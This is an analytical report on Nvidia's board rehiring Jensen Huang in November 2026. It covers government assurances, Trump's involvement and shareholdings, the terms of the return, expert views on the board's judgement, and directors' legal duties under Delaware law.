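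Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had changed his position most visibly. On 15 November he had urged the board to choose an outsider, and the week before the reinstatement he was still calling for a "dramatic shake-up" at Nvidia. Madhani and Rugaber report that by the weekend he and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were helping to persuade the directors to take Huang back. They do not explain why Bessent changed his mind, though the president's open support for Huang is the obvious reason. Senior officials who had publicly disagreed about Nvidia were now asking the board for the same thing.

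### What the officials could vouch for

Trump told The New York Times that he had checked with Blanche and Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief, before recommending Huang's return. He said he did not want to recommend it and "then all of a sudden have somebody get indicted". The officials reporters have named had access to different information.

| Official | Reported part | Could speak to | Could not settle |
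|---|---|---|---|
| Todd Blanche, attorney general | Gave assurances that others passed on | Whether federal prosecutors planned to charge Huang | Whether they would find new evidence later |
| Jay Clayton, intelligence chief | Trump consulted him | What the agencies knew about Huang and the businesswoman | Anything the agencies had missed |
| JD Vance, vice president | Spoke to Huang and made Trump's case to the board | The administration's attitude to Huang | The facts of the investigations |
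| Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary | Helped persuade the board | Export licences and his department's own inquiry | The criminal case over Megaspeed |
| Scott Bessent, treasury secretary | Helped persuade the board | The economic cost of Huang's absence | Whether Huang was a security risk |

Blanche's assurance was probably the most useful to the directors, because only the Justice Department knows whether it is about to charge someone. But it described only the department's position that weekend. The department was still investigating Megaspeed, and prosecutors can change their minds when a witness starts talking or a search turns up new records.

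Clayton could have told the directors the most about the spying allegations, but reporters describe him only as someone Trump consulted. Sources had told CNN on 12 November that officials disagreed about how strong the intelligence was. A short message that Huang was no threat could have reflected a new consensus among the agencies or only the view of senior officials. The directors would have needed to see some of the underlying intelligence to know which, and most of them probably lacked the necessary security clearance.

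All five officials also worked for Trump, who had said on 16 November that he would not mind Huang's return. Their assurances would have been stronger evidence if given before they knew his view. But they took a risk, since an indictment soon afterwards would have embarrassed them and Trump.

The export control committee was still hiring its specialist lawyers when Nvidia announced Huang's return, so the directors seem to have accepted the government's view before they had experts of their own who could question it.

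### Trump's claim of credit

On Sunday 22 November, Trump publicly urged the board to reinstate Huang, writing that this would be best for the company and the country. The directors met hours later. After the announcement, Trump called the board's decision "correct and proper" and Huang a "national treasure", Nolan reported. Trump also wrote that the government had "no reason to believe" that Huang's return posed any risk. Horsley, Bond and Kurtzleben (2026) reported his endorsement for NPR the same morning in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*.

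Trump was blunter in a telephone interview with CNBC. "I spoke to them, let me put it that way," he said of the directors. "And I convinced them." He said that they "did ask for assurance on the national security threat" and that his administration had given it, "at least with everything we know, and we know a lot" (Gioino, 2026, *'Totally involved'*). Steven Cheung, the White House communications director, confirmed that Trump had been "totally involved".

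Trump's participation in the board meeting is less certain. Semafor, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that he dialled in to argue for Huang. Kahn (2026), in *Incompetent or pragmatic?*, writes that Trump told CNBC he had done so. But Gioino, describing the same interview, writes that Trump did not say whether he had dialled in, only that he was "represented" at the meeting. Stanciuc adds that Trump would not say who had represented him.

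Trump and Nvidia agree that the government gave the directors assurances, but they disagree on how much certainty those provided. By Trump's account, his assurances covered only what officials knew. The board went further, presumably to reassure investors and customers, and declared without qualification that Huang's return "poses no national security risk".

Nvidia and Trump also disagree on who made the decision. Nvidia says the directors reached their own view after talking to Huang and receiving some information from Washington, while Trump says he persuaded them. Each had a reason to tell it that way. Trump likes to take credit when the stock market rises, and a board that admits giving in to a president invites lawsuits and doubts about its independence.

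The reporting supports Trump's version more than Nvidia's, because several newspapers independently described officials lobbying directors over the weekend, which Nvidia's account omits. But three directors reportedly wanted Huang back before Vance became involved, and Trump admitted that the fall in Nvidia's shares had made the others "a lot easier to convince" than a week and a half earlier. Most likely, the falling share price and the public campaign had already weakened the majority's opposition, and the government's assurances removed the best remaining reason to refuse.

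Trump also had money at stake. He held Nvidia shares worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025, up from at most $1.3 million a year earlier, according to Madhani and Rugaber. He bought up to $380,000 more in the weeks before the scandal, Gioino reports. If he still held most of these shares, the jump in their price on 23 November was worth millions to him. The White House says outside managers run the portfolio without his involvement, and the disclosures contain no evidence that he directed the trades.

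Federal conflict-of-interest rules do not formally bind a president. Richard Painter, who was chief ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Newsweek that Trump's shareholdings create a risk that he or his appointees will pursue policies that raise the value of his shares. The directors needed neutral information about Huang, but some of what they received came through Trump, who would profit if they rehired Huang.

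### The terms of Huang's return

Nvidia described several safeguards when it announced the reinstatement, but hardly any of them were conditions that Huang had to meet.

| Subject | Nvidia's position on 23 November | New that day? |
|---|---|---|
| Chair of the board | Jones stays | No |
| Board's investigation | Continues, and Huang will cooperate | No, he had promised this on 8 November |
| Government inquiries | Nvidia will continue to cooperate | No |
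| Export control committee | Is hiring specialist lawyers | Yes |
| Chief compliance officer | Search begins | Yes |
| Finding under the code of conduct | Not mentioned | |
| Reprimand or other discipline | Not mentioned | |
| Pay and unvested shares | Not mentioned | |
| Rules on relationships with employees | Not mentioned | |
| Huang's role in matters involving Megaspeed | Not mentioned | |
| Trial period or review date | Not mentioned | |

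The two new measures concern how the company manages legal risk in general. Neither deals with a chief executive's relationships with his staff, the reason Jones had given for the resignation. Nolan listed the internal controls on Huang among the questions that Huang's return raised.

The board and Huang may have agreed to private terms. For example, the board could have required him to report any future relationship or to stay out of decisions about a particular employee's pay. Nvidia would have to disclose a material new pay arrangement to the SEC, but not necessarily a personal commitment like these. Private terms can restrain an executive, but they do little to convince employees that the rules also apply to him.

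A pay cut would have been mostly symbolic for a man worth more than $100 billion. The more practical question is whether the board restored his unvested stock awards, which he would normally have lost by resigning. If it did, his eleven days away cost him almost nothing financially. If it did not, he has already paid a penalty that Nvidia could have mentioned in its own defence.

The board's most important omission was a finding on whether Huang violated the code of conduct. On 17 November Jones told investors that Huang's behaviour was inconsistent with the code, and less than a week later the board rehired him without withdrawing, confirming or explaining that statement. If the SEC asks whether the board has in effect exempted him from the code, Nvidia can answer that it accepted his resignation, but rehiring him weakens that answer. A manager who dismisses an employee for a similar relationship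 will also have trouble explaining why Huang was treated differently.

### The dispute over the board's judgement

Critics and defenders of the decision disagreed partly about Huang, but mostly about what a board is for. Huamani and Chan reported that Kathleen Day, who teaches at Johns Hopkins Carey Business School, thought it "crazy" to give in to pressure and bring back someone who had hurt the company's reputation. Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, thought the directors had done their duty. He told Kahn that their job was to generate long-term value for shareholders, and that the market's very positive reaction suggested they had.

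Fried is right that a board works for shareholders and has no general duty to punish immoral behaviour. But one morning's share price is weak evidence of long-term value. Some investors were probably relieved that the president now supported Nvidia, but he might have supported it under someone else too. The price had also been so low partly because the board had let Huang go and then refused to take him back.

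Two headhunters disagreed about the reinstatement. Jeff Christian, head of the search firm Christian & Timbers, told Kahn that Huang's "continued absence was a greater detriment to the company than his reinstatement". Umesh Ramakrishnan, a co-founder of the competing firm Kingsley Gate, said the board had publicly shown its "incompetence" by reversing the biggest decision it had ever made within six days.

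Both can be right. If losing Huang was a mistake that cost shareholders hundreds of billions of dollars, the directors were right to correct it, however foolish they looked. But they would also have been responsible for the mistake, and on 17 November they had ruled out correcting it. A board that considers a decision properly seldom needs to reverse it so quickly.

Corporate governance experts told CBS News that the reversal undermined the board's credibility and raised doubts about its commitment to enforcing Nvidia's own rules. One saw a "lack of courage" (*Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said*). Others complained of a "lack of backbone" and thought the board would now be nearly powerless (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia board shows "lack of backbone" in re-hiring Jensen Huang*).

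Peter Cohan, who teaches management at Babson College, told Huamani and Chan that the directors should have listened to Trump's request and kept looking for a new chief executive. By giving in, he said, they had shown Huang that "he can do anything he wants" and get away with it. A board supervises a chief executive largely through the threat of dismissal. Huang and the directors now know that if they push him out, the share price may collapse and the president may intervene, so the directors may hesitate longer next time.

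His supporters could reply that the directors did let him go when the facts seemed to require it, and accepted an enormous fall in the share price. Few boards have done that to a successful founder. Huang may also have been frightened by how quickly he lost the job. After his return he told staff he was "terribly sorry", Stanciuc reports. Both effects are possible, and his behaviour over the next few years will be better evidence than anything he or the directors said in November.

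Some defenders thought the board had to reinstate Huang. Dan Ives, of the investment firm Yorkville Ives, said it "knew it had no choice but to bring him back", according to Nolan. Three days earlier, Paul Graham, who founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, had written that everyone in tech thought the board had made a huge mistake, "Except the board. But they are not in tech." The last remark was unfair to Jones, who had led a large chip software company for years. Graham also overstated the agreement among technology leaders, since Sam Altman had declined to take a side.

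Linda Ford, who heads the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland, saw the board's lack of a choice as a failing. She told Kahn that directors struggle to stick to a decision when so much of the company's leadership depends on a single person. The directors had not prepared a successor, so they had little to reassure a panicking market with. On this view, they made their worst mistake years before November, by not planning for Huang's departure while he was popular and there was no crisis. Ford accepted that boards can change their minds, but thought shareholders would want to know what had changed while the investigation was still open.

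Lindsey Stewart, of the investment research firm Morningstar, expected many investors to welcome Huang's return because of his record. But she thought his return did not settle who was best placed to oversee the company's main risks. Proxy advisers, which recommend how shareholders should vote, will have to take a position on that before the 2027 annual meeting. They usually publish their advice a few weeks beforehand.

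#### Precedents

Sonnenfeld, the Yale professor who had opposed Huang's return beforehand, remained one of its harshest critics. He and his co-authors distinguish founders who lose a power struggle from executives who leave over misconduct or dishonesty. Apple forced Steve Jobs out in 1985 and took him back in 1997, and they argue that exile had changed him by then. Harry Stonecipher and Mark Hurd never got their jobs back. Boeing removed Stonecipher in 2005 over a consensual affair, and Hewlett-Packard made Hurd leave in 2010 because he had hidden his relationship with a contractor in his expense claims.

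Hurd's case can also support the Nvidia board's decision. Hewlett-Packard kept to its own decision, and Hurd joined its competitor Oracle within weeks. Hewlett-Packard replaced him with Léo Apotheker, whom it dismissed after less than a year. A director who remembered this might reasonably have doubted that holding firm would help Nvidia, though Hewlett-Packard's trouble came as much from the successor it picked as from losing Hurd.

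The closest precedent is OpenAI, where most of the directors who had dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" left the board when he returned. At Nvidia the same ten directors accepted Huang's resignation, refused his return and then rehired him. They have the advantage of knowing what he told them each time. But they have to supervise a man they have publicly accused of lacking candour, and if they find more misconduct, they will also be admitting that they were wrong to take him back.

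### Directors' legal duties

A court would ask much narrower questions than the governance experts did. Directors of a Delaware company owe it and its shareholders a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company and not for themselves or anyone else.

Under the business judgment rule, judges rarely second-guess a board's decision. In *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), Delaware's Supreme Court described the rule as a presumption that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A shareholder who sues must produce specific facts against that presumption, for example that most of the directors had a personal interest in the decision or were grossly negligent in preparing for it. Without such facts, the judge does not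 consider whether the decision was wise.

Directors sometimes fail this test. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the court found the board of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, grossly negligent for approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting without seeing a written valuation. Delaware soon changed its law to let companies protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, and nearly all large companies have done so. A shareholder who wants money from directors therefore usually has to prove disloyalty or bad faith.

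Directors can manage a senior appointment badly without breaking the law. Disney's directors hired Michael Ovitz as president in 1995 and let him leave fourteen months later with about $130 million. The trial judge found that they had fallen well short of best practice but ruled in their favour, and Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2006.

#### Deciding before the investigation ended

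Nvidia's directors prepared much better than Trans Union's. They had spent two weeks on little else, met Huang several times, and asked the government for information about the most serious allegation. No rule required them to wait for Kim's final report, which might have taken months while the company lacked a permanent chief executive.

The directors had to consider important information that they could reasonably get, and they had hired Kim to collect it. Their liability depends largely on what he and the board told each other before the vote. If the directors asked him for his findings so far and he had no serious concerns, a lawsuit would probably fail. If they never asked, they were careless but would probably not owe damages. If he warned them and they went ahead without a good reason, a shareholder could argue that they had knowingly ignored a danger. Courts can treat that as bad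 faith, and a company cannot protect its directors from liability for bad faith.

The board also had less drastic options than full reinstatement. Huang was due to answer questions from House committees on 1 December, eight days later, and the board could have waited to see how that went. It could have announced that it was reconsidering, which might have calmed investors, or rehired him on the condition that he would step aside if Kim found misconduct. The directors may have rejected these options because they would have prolonged the uncertainty. The law lets directors make that choice, but Nvidia has not disclosed whether they discussed any alternative.

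The directors' reliance on the government is legally unusual. Delaware law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on experts the company selected with reasonable care. Nvidia did not select Blanche, Clayton or Vance, so this protection may not apply to what they told the board. The directors can still cite those conversations as evidence that they tried to inform themselves.

The directors would not necessarily be disloyal to Nvidia if they gave in to a president whose administration controls its exports. They can honestly conclude that defying him would cost shareholders more than obeying. They would breach their duty if they put his wishes, or their own safety, ahead of the company's interests. Their shareholdings are unlikely to count against them, because every shareholder gained in proportion on 23 November. Jones's roughly seven million shares probably gained around $300 million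 that day.

#### The directors' own liability

Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, believes personal liability helps explain both of the board's decisions. In *Trump's 'assurance' to Nvidia's board over national security* (Rogelberg, 2026), she said that if the directors had not pushed Huang out, shareholders might have accused them of failing in their oversight or acquiescing in securities fraud. She thought his return became "inevitable" once the government's assurances removed that danger.

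This fits the timing well, but the assurances protected the directors less than Lipton suggests. Rogelberg describes them as what seems to be a White House guarantee exempting the board from liability, but the words she quotes from Trump concern only national security. A president cannot cancel a shareholder's claim under Delaware law. He has more influence over the Justice Department and the SEC, but none over California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who Huamani and Chan report is investigating Nvidia in connection with Huang's affair.

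The assurances would help most if someone accused the directors of ignoring a known spy risk, because the directors could show that they had asked the people best placed to know. The assurances would help much less if the problem turned out to be chip smuggling or misleading accounts.

The shareholder lawsuit of 10 November came before both the resignation and the reinstatement. It concerns what Nvidia told investors about Huang's relationship, and the business judgment rule is no defence against a claim that a company misled the market. The reversal could give a grievance to other investors, who sold after Jones ruled out Huang's return on 17 November and missed a rise of about a third the following Monday. To win, they would have to show that Jones's statement was misleading when he made it. It probably was not, because only three directors reportedly supported Huang that day.

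A lawsuit against the directors over the reinstatement itself would face another obstacle, because the company has not obviously lost anything from it. That could change if prosecutors charged Huang or the US government penalized Nvidia over exports. Shareholders can prepare for a lawsuit by asking to inspect the board's minutes, which Delaware law allows if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible misconduct. The minutes of 22 November should record who addressed the directors, including whether Kim did.

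### Consequences up to early December

*‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Kress gave up the chief executive's job on 23 November and remained chief financial officer. Jones and Huang both thanked her in the announcement, and Nvidia mentioned no promotion or reward. Her position is delicate because she led the company while the directors looked for a permanent replacement for Huang, and she now reports to him again. Nolan counted her future among the open questions. She was still chief financial officer on 4 December, when Nvidia delayed its quarterly report.

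The board had satisfied the president, but not Congress. Elizabeth Warren called the decision "reckless" and said that Huang, other executives and the directors "still owe Congress answers", Huamani and Chan reported. Warren, the incoming chair of the Senate Banking Committee, will soon have much more power over its hearings. Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democratic senator from New York, said that "a boardroom vote does not resolve a national security risk" and also wanted the directors to testify in public.

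Day thought shareholders should "demand a new board". Nada Kakabadse, a professor at Henley Business School in Britain, told Huamani and Chan that directors should serve eight years at most, because after that they are no longer really independent. Nasdaq has no such limit, while Britain's governance code treats more than nine years as a possible sign that a director has lost independence. Five of the ten directors who rehired Huang had served more than eight years: Coxe, Jones, Seawell, Stevens and Hudson.

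On 30 November Semafor reported that Nvidia was considering adding or replacing directors. The board could easily add a director by creating a seat, as it did for Suzanne Nora Johnson in May. To replace a director, it would need that person to resign or would have to leave them off its list of candidates for the next annual meeting.

Replacing directors could strengthen or weaken the board, depending on who leaves and who chooses their successors. If several of the longest-serving directors retired and the governance committee found replacements with no ties to Huang, that would address much of the criticism about the board's independence. Huang does not sit on that committee, but he is a director again and can vote on new appointments. If the directors who most firmly opposed his return left instead, he would face less resistance than before he resigned.
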